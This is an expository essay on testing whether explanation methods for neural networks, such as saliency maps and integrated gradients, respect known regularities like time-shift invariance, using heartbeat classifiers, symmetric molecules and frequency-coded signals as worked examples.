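# Checking explanations of AI models against known regularities in the training data

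## What it means to check an explanation against a known regularity

Explanation methods describe how a trained model arrives at its outputs. People need them because a neural network's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them. For example, a network might sort electrocardiograms, which record the same heartbeat over and over, into normal and abnormal. An explanation method shades some stretches of the trace to mark what the network relied on. The shading is hard to test because nobody has the right answer to compare it with, and anyone who did would not need the method.

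One way to check an explanation of a model is to compare it with something people already know about the data. In a heart recording, for example, the trace repeats at a fixed interval, and a recording that starts half a second later shows the same heart in the same condition. These facts are known regularities, which are properties of a dataset that someone has established without using the model or the explanation. In artificial data, the experimenter can plant a regularity, for instance by hiding a short bump in noise and letting only the bump decide the label. If the network has learned the regularity, an accurate explanation should show it, and a researcher can measure whether it does.

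The common alternative is to look at a heat map and judge whether it seems sensible. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and found that many studies still rely on informal inspection of a few examples. It also notes that a sensible-looking heat map can come from a sound model and a sound method, or from a flawed model and a flawed method whose errors hide each other. An odd-looking one can mean that either the model or the method has failed, and the heat map does not show which.

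### Kinds of explanation

Most research concerns feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. A saliency map shows these scores as an image. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) also covers two other kinds of explanation. Example importance scores the training examples instead, so an explanation might list the twenty old recordings that most influenced a diagnosis. Concept-based explanation identifies which human-understandable concepts the model detects in an input, such as "irregular rhythm" present and "raised baseline" absent.

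Other methods describe what goes on inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express that activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers also look for circuits, which are subsets of the model's components that carry out a particular computation. They test circuits by causal intervention, which means changing part of the internal activity and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

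### Gradients and baselines

The simplest attribution method is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivate it with a linear model. If the score for a class is $S(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of $w_i$ tells how much input $i$ matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular input $x_0$ a linear approximation works, and its weights are the derivatives of the score at that point. The saliency of input $i$ is then

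$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right| \text{ at } x_0.$$

One backward pass through the network computes all of these. For a signal over time, the same formula gives one score per time step.

A gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change, so it can be badly misleading as an explanation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input: $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the output also rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ is the only input.

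Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a reference input $x'$, the baseline, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average gradient is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path.

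The method needs a baseline because assigning credit to a cause means comparing with a case where the cause is absent. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black picture, which carries no signal and gets a score near zero. For time series, the usual choices are all zeros or the mean of the inputs (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023, *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*). The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ makes the attribution zero wherever the signal equals the baseline, so with an all-zero baseline, a sine wave gets no credit when it crosses zero, whatever the network does there. Some of the rhythm in such a map therefore comes from the signal itself and would appear for almost any model.

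### Periods, shifts and symmetries

The regularities at issue are mostly of a few mathematical types.

- A signal is periodic if it repeats after a fixed interval, the period $P$, so that $x(t+P) = x(t)$. A heart beating steadily 75 times a minute gives a trace with a period of 0.8 seconds.
- A task is time-invariant if shifting the input in time leaves the correct answer unchanged, and a model is time-invariant if the shift leaves its output unchanged. An abnormal heartbeat is still abnormal when the recorder starts late.
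- A symmetry group is a set of transformations that preserve the information in the data. It includes doing nothing, it contains an inverse for each member, and any two members in succession amount to a third. The 100 ways of sliding a 100-sample recording along, with whatever falls off the end reappearing at the start, form one.
- A function $f$ is invariant under a group if $f(gx) = f(x)$ for every transformation $g$ in it. The probability that a picture contains a cat stays put when the cat moves one pixel to the right.
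- A function is equivariant if its output transforms along with its input, $f(gx) = g'f(x)$, where $g'$ is the matching transformation of the output. An outline around the cat moves one pixel to the right with the cat.

Crabbé and van der Schaar apply the last two ideas to explanations. If a model is time-invariant, shifting a recording should not change which training examples matter most for it, so example importance should be invariant. A saliency map should move with the signal, so it should be equivariant. Suppose the recording holds a whole number of identical beats and shifts wrap around. Shifting it by one period gives back the same recording, and so the same map. Because an equivariant map also moves by one period, it must repeat with the beat.

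Many of these regularities are easier to see in terms of frequency. Any recording of $n$ samples is a sum of sine and cosine waves, called its Fourier components, that each complete a whole number of cycles over the recording. Each component has a frequency, an amplitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where in its cycle it starts). A signal with period $P$ contains only components whose frequencies are multiples of $1/P$. A wrap-around shift changes the phases of a signal's components but not their amplitudes.

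### The regularity and the learner's assumption

All of this describes data and functions, and whether a network conforms to it depends partly on the network's inductive bias. Many solutions usually fit the training data equally well. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) follows the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in using the term "inductive bias" for whatever makes a learning algorithm prefer one of these solutions independently of the observed data. Least-squares line fitting, for instance, reflects the assumption that the data come from a straight line plus Gaussian noise. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) defines the bias more strictly, as a minimal set of assumptions $B$ from which the algorithm's prediction can be deduced, given the training data and a new input.

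Neural networks have such assumptions built into their architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the signal, so its output shifts when its input shifts. If the network then averages over all positions, the final output no longer depends on where a pattern was, apart from edge effects and any downsampling. A fully connected layer has separate weights for every position and builds in very few assumptions.

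Checking an explanation requires distinguishing the network's bias from the regularity in the data. Heart recordings are time-invariant whichever network someone trains on them. A fully connected network has no built-in assumption that shifted recordings should be treated alike, though it may learn to treat them alike from enough examples. A convolutional network with averaging has that assumption built in, even for tasks where it is false, such as when the label depends on whether a bump comes early or late. Battaglia and colleagues note that such mismatched biases hurt performance by constraining the learner too much.

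### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work often treated as the same: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have one without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce fluent and sensible reasons, with no guarantee that the classifier works that way.

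They also invent a more troubling case, in which a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, so the system would do well in a user study even though every highlight misdescribes the model. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. They add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when, say, a judge relies on it, especially because even experts tend to trust explanations too readily.

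Their guidelines also rule out human-provided correct answers, because such answers encode what a model *should* do. The same reasoning is a serious objection to any test based on known regularities. A cardiologist expects the important part of a heart trace to recur with every beat, so a map that highlights the same part of every beat looks right to her. The test could end up only quantifying how plausible a map looks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, makes a similar objection to scoring saliency maps by whether they highlight the labelled object, because the true explanation depends on both the input and the model, and the score does not take the model into account. I think the objection succeeds against anyone who treats the regularity as the correct explanation.

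 It has much less force once the test includes separate evidence about what the model does.

### The logic of the check

If the data contains the regularity, the model uses it, and the explanation is faithful to the model, then the explanation shows the regularity.

If the explanation does not show the regularity, at least one of the three premises is false, but the result alone does not show which. The physicist Pierre Duhem described the same problem in science, arguing that experiments only ever test hypotheses in groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they again proposed an undiscovered planet,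 which they called Vulcan, but this time Newton's theory was wrong.

When a regularity is planted or well established, it is usually safe to assume that it is in the data, so a failed check points to a problem with either the model or the explanation. The failure counts against the explanation method only if the model uses the regularity, and models can often predict well without it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) re-examined an image benchmark that assumed a model would need a particular part of the picture. A model trained on it could reach high accuracy from the foreground alone, the background alone, or both, so an attribution method that pointed to the "wrong" part might have been describing the model correctly. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) likewise cites experiments in which deep networks did not necessarily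 use the important features encoded in synthetic data.

Suppose the explanation does show the regularity. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) defends a version of the severity requirement in which data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. Here the claim is that the method is faithful. A fake method that ignores the network and returns the input signal as its saliency map would pass both the periodicity check and the shift check perfectly, because its map repeats with the heartbeat and moves when the recording moves. Passing these checks therefore does not distinguish a real method from the fake one.

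Each half of this argument needs a control, and the first control is independent evidence about the model. Time-invariance is easy to test by shifting the input and seeing whether the output changes. For a planted feature, a researcher can remove the feature and measure the drop in the model's output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds its reference explanations this way, scoring each component $S_j$ of an input by $g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$, where $x \setminus S_j$ is the input with that component altered. These scores are meant to capture what influences the model's prediction, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. Researchers disagree about whether explanations should follow the model or the data in such cases.

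Removing part of an input may make it unlike anything in the network's training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about natural images. When a signal repeats, removal may instead have too little effect. If a trace has ten identical beats, deleting one may not change the output even though the network uses all ten. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* avoids some of these problems by designing the data so that no model can score well without the target feature.

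The second control is a comparison with something known to be wrong, either a fake method, such as the one that copies the input, or a fake model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the random network yields an equally regular explanation, the regularity comes from the input, the architecture or the method, not from training. The paper calls this test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of a trained network can all pass it and fit the observed behaviour equally well.

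## A heartbeat shifted in time: do explanations move with the signal?

The surest way to know that a model uses a regularity is to build it into the network. Crabbé and van der Schaar did this with electrocardiograms from the MIT-BIH collection. Each recording covers one heartbeat in 187 samples and is labeled normal or abnormal. Their classifier is a convolutional network that wraps its filters around the ends of the recording, then averages their outputs over all positions. Shifting the recording by any number of samples, with the end reappearing at the start, therefore leaves the classifier's output unchanged.

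A faithful saliency map of this network therefore has to move with the recording, while the influential training examples and the detected concepts stay the same. Any other result is an error in the explanation, because the model gives the same output for both recordings. The cyclic shift makes the model's invariance exact, but it is an idealisation. A real recorder that starts late loses the beginning of the beat instead of wrapping it round to the end.

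### The two scores

Crabbé and van der Schaar measure how far an explanation $e$ departs from the expected behaviour by averaging over all the transformations $g$ in the symmetry group $G$:

$$\mathrm{Inv}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\big[e(gx),\, e(x)\big], \qquad \mathrm{Equiv}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\big[e(gx),\, g\,e(x)\big].$$

The invariance score compares the explanation of the shifted recording with the original explanation, and suits explanations based on influential examples or concepts. The equivariance score, which suits saliency maps, shifts the original explanation by the same amount as the recording before comparing the two.

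The similarity $s$ is usually the cosine similarity, $s(a,b) = a \cdot b / (\|a\|\,\|b\|)$. It is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposites. Doubling every score in a map doesn't change $s$, which is reasonable if readers care only about which parts matter more than others. When the explanation is a list of yes-or-no answers about concepts, $s$ is the share of answers that agree.

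A computer can try all 187 shifts of a heartbeat, but some symmetry groups are too large to test in full. For example, a cloud of 1,000 points represents the same object whatever order the points are listed in, and the number of possible orders has more than 2,500 digits. For these groups, Crabbé and van der Schaar draw 50 random transformations for each test example. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, limits the chance that the estimate is off by $t$ or more to $2\exp(-N_{\text{test}}N_{\text{samp}}t^2/2)$. With 1,000 test examples and 50 samples each, the chance of an error above 0.02 is below one in 10,000.

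### An example by hand

The model $f(x) = \sum_t x_t^2$ adds up the squared samples of a recording, such as the four-sample recording $x = (3,1,0,0)$. It is shift-invariant because the order of the terms does not affect their sum. On the straight path from a baseline $b$ to $x$, the derivative with respect to sample $t$ changes linearly from $2b_t$ to $2x_t$, so its average is $b_t + x_t$. Integrated gradients multiplies this average by $x_t - b_t$, which gives sample $t$ an attribution of $x_t^2 - b_t^2$.

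With an all-zero baseline the map is $(9,1,0,0)$. If the signal moves one step to the right, the map becomes $(0,9,1,0)$, and the equivariance score is 1. With the baseline $(2,0,0,0)$, the map no longer moves with the signal:

| Shift | Input | Map | Original map, shifted | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (5, 1, 0, 0) | (5, 1, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0, 3, 1, 0) | (−4, 9, 1, 0) | (0, 5, 1, 0) | 0.91 |
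| 2 | (0, 0, 3, 1) | (−4, 0, 9, 1) | (0, 0, 5, 1) | 0.91 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0, 3) | (−3, 0, 0, 9) | (1, 0, 0, 5) | 0.87 |

The average is about 0.92, which overstates how well the explanation moves with the signal. The credit for the peak jumps from 5 to 9, and an empty sample gets −4. The average also includes the shift by zero, which always scores a perfect 1. This has little effect when there are 187 shifts, but a large one when there are only four.

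It is debatable whether the maps in the table are wrong. Each one sums to 6, which equals $f(x) - f(b)$, so each correctly accounts for how the signal differs from a fixed reference. It is fair to require equivariance only of an explanation of what matters to the model in the signal itself. A reader who takes the maps that way will wrongly conclude that the position of the peak matters to this model.

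### Which explanations must pass

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove under what conditions an explanation of an invariant model must score 1. For integrated gradients, let $g$ be a shift and $b$ a baseline that $g$ leaves unchanged.

1. Since $gx - b = g(x - b)$, the path from $b$ to $gx$ is the path from $b$ to $x$ with every point shifted.
2. The model gives the same output at corresponding points of the two paths, so the gradients along one path are the shifted gradients of the other. The same holds for their averages.
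3. The last step multiplies the average gradient by $x - b$, sample by sample. Multiplying two lists and then shifting the result is the same as shifting both lists and then multiplying, so the whole map shifts.

The third step works because a shift only reorders the samples. Rotating a picture by 45 degrees blends neighbouring pixels, so the proof does not cover this rotation.

| Explanation | Computed from | Expected behaviour | Guaranteed |
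|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Gradients | Equivariant | If the transformation only reorders the input and leaves the baseline unchanged |
| Feature importance | Replacing parts of the input | Equivariant | On the same two conditions |
| Example importance | The model's loss | Invariant | Always |
| Example importance | Internal activity | Invariant | If the chosen layer is invariant |
| Concepts | Internal activity | Invariant | If the chosen layer is invariant |

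The loss measures how wrong the output is for a given label. It depends on the recording only through the output, which stays the same when the recording shifts, so nothing computed from the loss can change either. The activity of the heartbeat network's convolutional layers, however, moves with the signal, and only the average at the end removes the dependence on position.

Only a flat line stays the same under every cyclic shift, so the condition on baselines allows an all-zero trace but rules out a typical heartbeat. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) argue for a resting heartbeat as the baseline, because no heart produces an all-zero trace and cardiologists judge a recording against the resting heartbeat. But a fixed resting heartbeat causes the problem shown in the table above. They illustrate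 this with two segments recorded during running, which start at different points in the cardiac cycle and get inconsistent attributions.

Their solution is to slide the resting trace $b$ until it best matches the target $t$. For each shift $p$ within one cardiac cycle, they multiply the two traces sample by sample and add up the products:

$$c(p) = \sum_k t_k\, b_{k+p},$$

with the index of $b$ wrapping round at the end of the cycle. They then use the shift whose $c(p)$ is furthest from zero. The length of a cycle comes from the average interval between beats. In the four-sample example this rule always places the baseline's 2 under the signal's 3. The map is then $(5,1,0,0)$ wherever the signal starts, moved along with it, and the score returns to 1. One weakness is that the rule ignores the sign of $c(p)$, which lets a strong upside-down match beat a weaker upright one.

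Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* that if a model is invariant under a rearrangement $T$ of the pixels, such as a quarter-turn, then applying $T$ to both the input and the baseline also applies $T$ to the attribution map. Their theorem concerns a variant of integrated gradients that introduces an image's broad structure before its fine detail, and the ordinary method is a limiting case. The baseline therefore does not have to be flat, as long as it moves with the signal.

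### Which methods failed

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested twelve explanation methods on seven datasets.

| Dataset | Data | Model | Transformations | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms | Single heartbeats | Convolutional network | Cyclic shifts in time | 1,000 |
| Mutagenicity | Molecules as graphs | Graph neural network | Reordering the atoms | 433 |
| ModelNet40 | 3D objects as point clouds | Deep Set | Reordering the points | 1,000 |
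| IMDb | Film reviews | Bag-of-words network | Reordering the words | 500 |
| FashionMNIST | Pictures of clothes | Convolutional network | Horizontal and vertical shifts | 500 |
| CIFAR100 | Photographs | Wide residual network | Quarter-turns and reflections | 500 |
| STL10 | Photographs | Wide residual network | Quarter-turns and reflections | 500 |

The first five models are exactly invariant, so any score below 1 on them is a failure of the explanation. Among the feature-importance methods, Gradient SHAP and feature permutation failed. Both compare the input with randomly drawn reference values, which need not stay the same under a shift. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose five pictures of clothes to illustrate the problem. The similarity between the Gradient SHAP map of the shifted picture and the shifted map of the original ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, although the network's prediction was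 the same for both pictures.

Influence functions and TracIn, which use the loss to find influential training examples, were consistently invariant, as the theory predicts. Methods that use internal activity were invariant when applied to the model's invariant layers, but not when applied to earlier ones. For example, a concept classifier may detect a premature ventricular beat in a recording but miss it after the recording is shifted in time. Both recordings contain the same beat, so the classifier depends partly on position. It learned from 200 recordings, and nothing in its design makes it ignore position.

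Averaging repairs this kind of failure. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the explanation by

$$e_{\text{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} e(gx).$$

Shifting the recording first only reorders the terms in the sum, so $e_{\text{inv}}$ cannot change. Each saliency map has to be shifted back into place before averaging. In tests of this repair on concept classifiers for heartbeats and clothes, the invariance score rose steadily with the number of shifts in the average and reached 1 when the average included all of them.

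### Models that are almost invariant

Few networks in use are exactly invariant. The two photograph classifiers have a strong built-in tendency to ignore rotations and reflections, but training can weaken it. Crabbé and van der Schaar also built heartbeat and clothing networks without the final average, so each position has its own weights in the next layer. The ones they trained on randomly shifted copies of the data learned to be almost invariant.

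The explanations were much less robust to shifts than the predictions. As the photograph classifiers trained, their predictions stayed nearly invariant, but the equivariance of their gradients collapsed. The heartbeat network trained on shifted copies showed the same gap. For the STL10 classifier, on photographs from a different collection with the same classes, integrated gradients had an equivariance score of 0.87, DeepLift 0.85 and Gradient SHAP 0.81, while influence functions and TracIn had invariance scores of 0.99. Tetková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, similarly found that image classifiers' explanations were typically less robust to altered images than their classification performance was, whether or not training had included altered images.

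A small change to the worked example can alter the gradient a lot while barely changing the prediction. Adding $0.01\sin(1000\,x_1)$ to the sum of squares changes the output of 10 by at most 0.01, but it can change the derivative with respect to the first sample by as much as 10. The original derivative at the peak is only 6. The gradient depends on how steep a function is, and a function can be steep in many places without rising far. Integrated gradients would average out this particular ripple, but its scores also fell in the experiments, so averaging along a path does not reliably prevent the problem.

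Crabbé and van der Schaar expect a faithful explanation of an approximately invariant model to keep a high score, but this is less clear than it is for exact invariance. The gradient of the rippled function is correct, and it breaks the symmetry because the function does. A low score on an almost invariant network may therefore reveal an irregularity in the model that doesn't show in its predictions. Whether the low score counts as a failure depends on what the reader wants to know. For a clinician who wants to know which part of the beat the diagnosis depends on, such a gradient is accurate but not very useful.

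From these experiments Crabbé and van der Schaar derive five guidelines:

1. For feature importance, use a baseline that the transformations leave unchanged, with a method that does not replace it by random values.
2. For influential examples, prefer methods based on the loss, or else take the internal activity from an invariant layer.
3. Train concept classifiers on invariant layers.
4. If an explanation still varies, average it over more and more transformations until the score is high enough, provided the model itself is invariant.
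5. Do not assume that a method which is robust on an invariant model will be robust on an almost invariant one.

### Passing without describing the model

A map that gives every sample in the signal the same score has an equivariance score of exactly 1, because a flat map looks the same after any shift, but it contains no information about which part of the heartbeat matters. A high invariance score is even easier to get. A method that returns the same twenty training recordings for every patient never changes its answer, so it passes even if those recordings are irrelevant.

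Researchers had noticed this weakness in related measures. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the sensitivity of an explanation as the most it can change when the input changes slightly, and point out that a constant explanation minimises it. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) likewise notes that an explainer that gave the same wrong explanation for every input would be perfectly stable. On heartbeats, Crabbé and van der Schaar found correlations between sensitivity and equivariance of −0.62 to −0.23, depending on the method. The two measure different things, but the flat map gets a perfect score on both.

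The usual axioms for attribution are of limited help here. Suppose a method uses a flat baseline $b$ and divides $f(x) - f(b)$ equally among all the samples. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, so the method satisfies completeness. Another axiom, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) call sensitivity in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, assigns zero to any input that never affects the output. The equal split also satisfies this axiom on every shift-invariant model, because a shift-invariant model that ignores one position must ignore every position, so its output is constant and every score is zero. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that, for a model that depends on a single input, the two axioms together require all the credit to go to that input. The equal split violates this requirement, but such a model is not shift-invariant, so tests on shift-invariant models alone will never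 reveal the violation.

Comparing the map with the model's behaviour does expose it. Yeh and colleagues define infidelity as the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation implies and the actual change when part of the input is altered. For $x = (3,1,0,0)$, setting each sample to zero in turn lowers the output by 9, 1, 0 and 0. The map $(9,1,0,0)$ implies exactly these drops, so its infidelity is zero. The equal split implies a drop of 2.5 each time, so its infidelity is 14.25, even though both maps have an equivariance score of 1.

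Averaging over shifts has the same limitation. A method that ignores the model and always gives the whole score to the first sample becomes the flat map after back-shifting and averaging, so it passes. The flawed baseline $(2,0,0,0)$ does somewhat better. Its averaged map for $(3,1,0,0)$ is $(8,0,-1,-1)$, which moves perfectly with the signal but gives no credit to the second sample, even though setting that sample to zero lowers the output by 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar advise treating an averaged explanation as a description of a whole class of shifted signals, and preferring a method that is invariant by design when one exists.

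*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find causally faithful ones, because insights that hold across different robust explanations should reveal what those explanations have in common. Yeh and colleagues provide some evidence for a modest version of this claim. When they smoothed existing attributions by averaging over nearby inputs, both sensitivity and infidelity fell in most cases. Those attributions already drew on the model, so smoothing could remove noise and keep the signal. Yeh and colleagues also warn against reducing sensitivity without limit, because this eventually produces a constant map, which gives the same explanation for every input. Equivariance is therefore necessary, but far from sufficient, for an explanation to be faithful to what an invariant model uses.

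### Building equivariance in

Several methods from 2026 produce equivariant maps by design. Whether a method is equivariant depends on the transformations considered. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists integrated gradients as satisfying the symmetry axiom, which requires equal scores for interchangeable inputs, and two variants, Guided IG and Blur IG, as failing it. Blur IG starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it, so scrambling the pixels changes its path. But blurring and shifting give the same result in either order, as long as the edges wrap around. A method can therefore fail the general axiom and still produce explanations that move correctly with a heartbeat.

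Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, deal with vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and process the patches together. Attribution maps for these networks often contain a grid that follows the patch boundaries. DAVE first removes from the gradient the part that comes from changes in the network's own attention weights and other input-dependent settings. It then rotates and shifts the image slightly, computes a map $W$ for each version, moves every map back and averages them:

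$$W^{\text{eq}}(X) = \int_G \tau^{-1}\, W(\tau X)\, d\nu(\tau),$$

where $\nu$ is a distribution over small transformations $\tau$. Whatever moves with the image survives, and the grid, which stays in place, fades.

The resulting maps look cleaner, and Wróbel and colleagues report that they are more stable and precise than those of earlier methods. However, the grid may be part of how the network works, since the network processes images in patches. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that such components contribute to the model's overall behaviour, but remove them because they reveal little about individual predictions. This is sensible for finding the dog in the picture, but the averaging also removes evidence of whether the network depends on where the patch boundaries fall. Kim and colleagues make a related distinction about their own method. The mathematical optimality of their path does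 not establish that its attributions are faithful, which they treat as a matter for experiments.

Equivariance can also be used to train a network. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, add a penalty when a network's attribution for a flipped image differs from the flipped attribution for the original. They warn that matching maps don't guarantee that the network relied on matching evidence, particularly when the attribution method has limited faithfulness. They therefore replace gradients with a search that shows the network different sets of image regions and keeps those that support the prediction. For the original image, the search adds regions until they alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7. Training then encourages the network to select the corresponding regions in the same order in the flipped image.

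On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised attribution stability from 0.14 to 0.27 for a vision transformer and lowered accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. The network also did much better on two standard attribution tests, which add or delete the highest-ranked regions and measure how the output changes. Those tests closely resemble the search that supplied the training signal, so some improvement is unsurprising. Accuracy on transformed images is more independent evidence, and it rose only slightly on the full ImageNet collection, by 0.55 points for one network and 0.33 for another. Once training has rewarded consistent maps, a high equivariance score from the same kind of map is also much less useful as a test.

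### Symmetric molecules and forced ties

Equivariance has a drawback when the input is symmetric. If a transformation $\sigma$ leaves an input $x$ unchanged ($\sigma x = x$), an equivariant map $e$ must satisfy $e(x) = e(\sigma x) = \sigma e(x)$, so it gives equal scores to parts that $\sigma$ exchanges. A report that shows only the most important stretch of a perfectly repeating recording therefore has to choose arbitrarily among several identical beats.

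Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, study this problem in molecules. An automorphism is a relabelling of a graph's nodes that leaves the graph unchanged, and 93.4% of the molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset have a non-trivial one. Explanations of graph networks usually consist of the $k$ highest-scoring edges, which in a molecule are chemical bonds. When a cut-off of ten edges falls in the middle of a tie, their order in a computer file typically determines which of the tied edges appear in the explanation.

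Xu and colleagues examined 25 molecules from a smaller dataset, MUTAG, that each have two interchangeable nitro groups. Integrated gradients gave both groups the same total score, but in six of the 25 molecules the ten-edge explanation included exactly one of them. Each time, swapping in the other group left the model's output unchanged to within rounding error. The rate is 24%, but the sample is small and the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 43%. GNNExplainer, which finds explanations by optimisation and is not exactly equivariant, also scored the two groups differently. In one molecule it gave them scores of 3.515 and 1.198, although the model's outputs for the corresponding parts were identical.

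A stability test does not detect this. Xu and colleagues broke ties in three ways and measured how well repeated explanations agreed. Always taking the first edge in the file scored a perfect 1, choosing at random scored 0.80, and showing all the tied edges scored 1. Taking the first edge is as arbitrary as choosing at random, but it gives the same result every time. They propose reporting complete sets of interchangeable edges. On MUTAG, this added 0.43 edges per explanation on average and took about a tenth of a millisecond per molecule.

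The symmetry that matters is that of the information the model reads, which may differ from the symmetry of the molecule. A standard chemical drawing gives the two oxygen atoms of a nitro group different bonds. The network in these experiments does not read bond types, so it cannot distinguish the two atoms, and a map that favoured one of them would misrepresent the model even though it matched the drawing. Xu and colleagues also trained networks that do read bond types. On MUTAG, such a network distinguished 99.7% of the pairs of atoms that only bond types can separate. On Mutagenicity, a network of the same design distinguished 13.9%, because the bond types there vary less and are less useful for the task.

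## Signals told apart by their frequency

A heartbeat has landmarks that a map over time can highlight. In other data, the classes differ only in how fast a signal repeats, so no single moment identifies the class. Suppose every recording is a sine wave of amplitude 1 in a window of 100 samples. Waves in class A complete 5 cycles per window, waves in class B complete 8, and all of them start at a random point in the cycle. A single sample then does not help identify the class, because each value between −1 and 1 is equally likely to come from A or B.

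### Ten humps

Written out in its Fourier components, a recording of $n$ samples is

$$x_t = \sum_k \left[a_k \cos\frac{2\pi k t}{n} + b_k \sin\frac{2\pi k t}{n}\right],$$

and the power at frequency $k$ is $p_k = a_k^2 + b_k^2$, the squared amplitude of the wave with $k$ cycles per window. Let the model compute $f(x) = p_5 - p_8$ and answer A when the result is positive. A 5-cycle signal scores 1 and an 8-cycle signal scores −1.

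For a pure 5-cycle signal, $p_8$ is at its minimum of zero and adds nothing to the gradient. The $p_5$ term gives $\partial f/\partial x_t = 4x_t/n$. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common attribution method, yields

$$x_t\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = \frac{4x_t^2}{n}.$$

With 100 samples, each peak and trough gets about 0.04 and each zero crossing gets nothing. Five cycles have five peaks and five troughs, so the map shows ten equal humps.

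The map is correct in that setting sample $t$ to zero lowers the output by exactly $4x_t^2/n$. It also repeats with the signal and moves when the signal moves. But it suggests that the model detects peaks and troughs, which are just as high in signals of class B. The classes differ in the spacing of the peaks, which is not a property of any single sample. Deleting the half of the samples with the largest values reduces the output to about 3% of the original, but the output stays positive and the model still answers A. Keeping only that half leaves about two thirds of the original output, and the model again answers A.

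The humps come from the input, so a reader could count them and work out that the signal has 5 cycles even if the model ignores frequency. For example, $h(x) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_t x_t^2$, a rescaled version of the sum of squares from the heartbeat example, measures total power. It gives 1 for both classes, so it cannot tell them apart. Yet on a 5-cycle signal, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline produces the same map for $f$ and $h$, assigning $2x_t^2/n$ to each sample.

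### Putting a transform in front of the model

A researcher can get scores for frequencies from the same network without retraining it:

1. Transform the recording into its Fourier components, $z = T(x)$. Here $z$ is the list of all $a_k$ and $b_k$.
2. Define a new model $g(z) = f(T^{-1}(z))$, which rebuilds the recording from its components and passes it to the original network. The weights and the output stay the same.
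3. Apply the attribution method to $g$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_k} = \sum_t \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}\cos\frac{2\pi k t}{n},$$

with a sine in place of the cosine for $b_k$. The sum measures how much of wave $k$ the time gradient contains.

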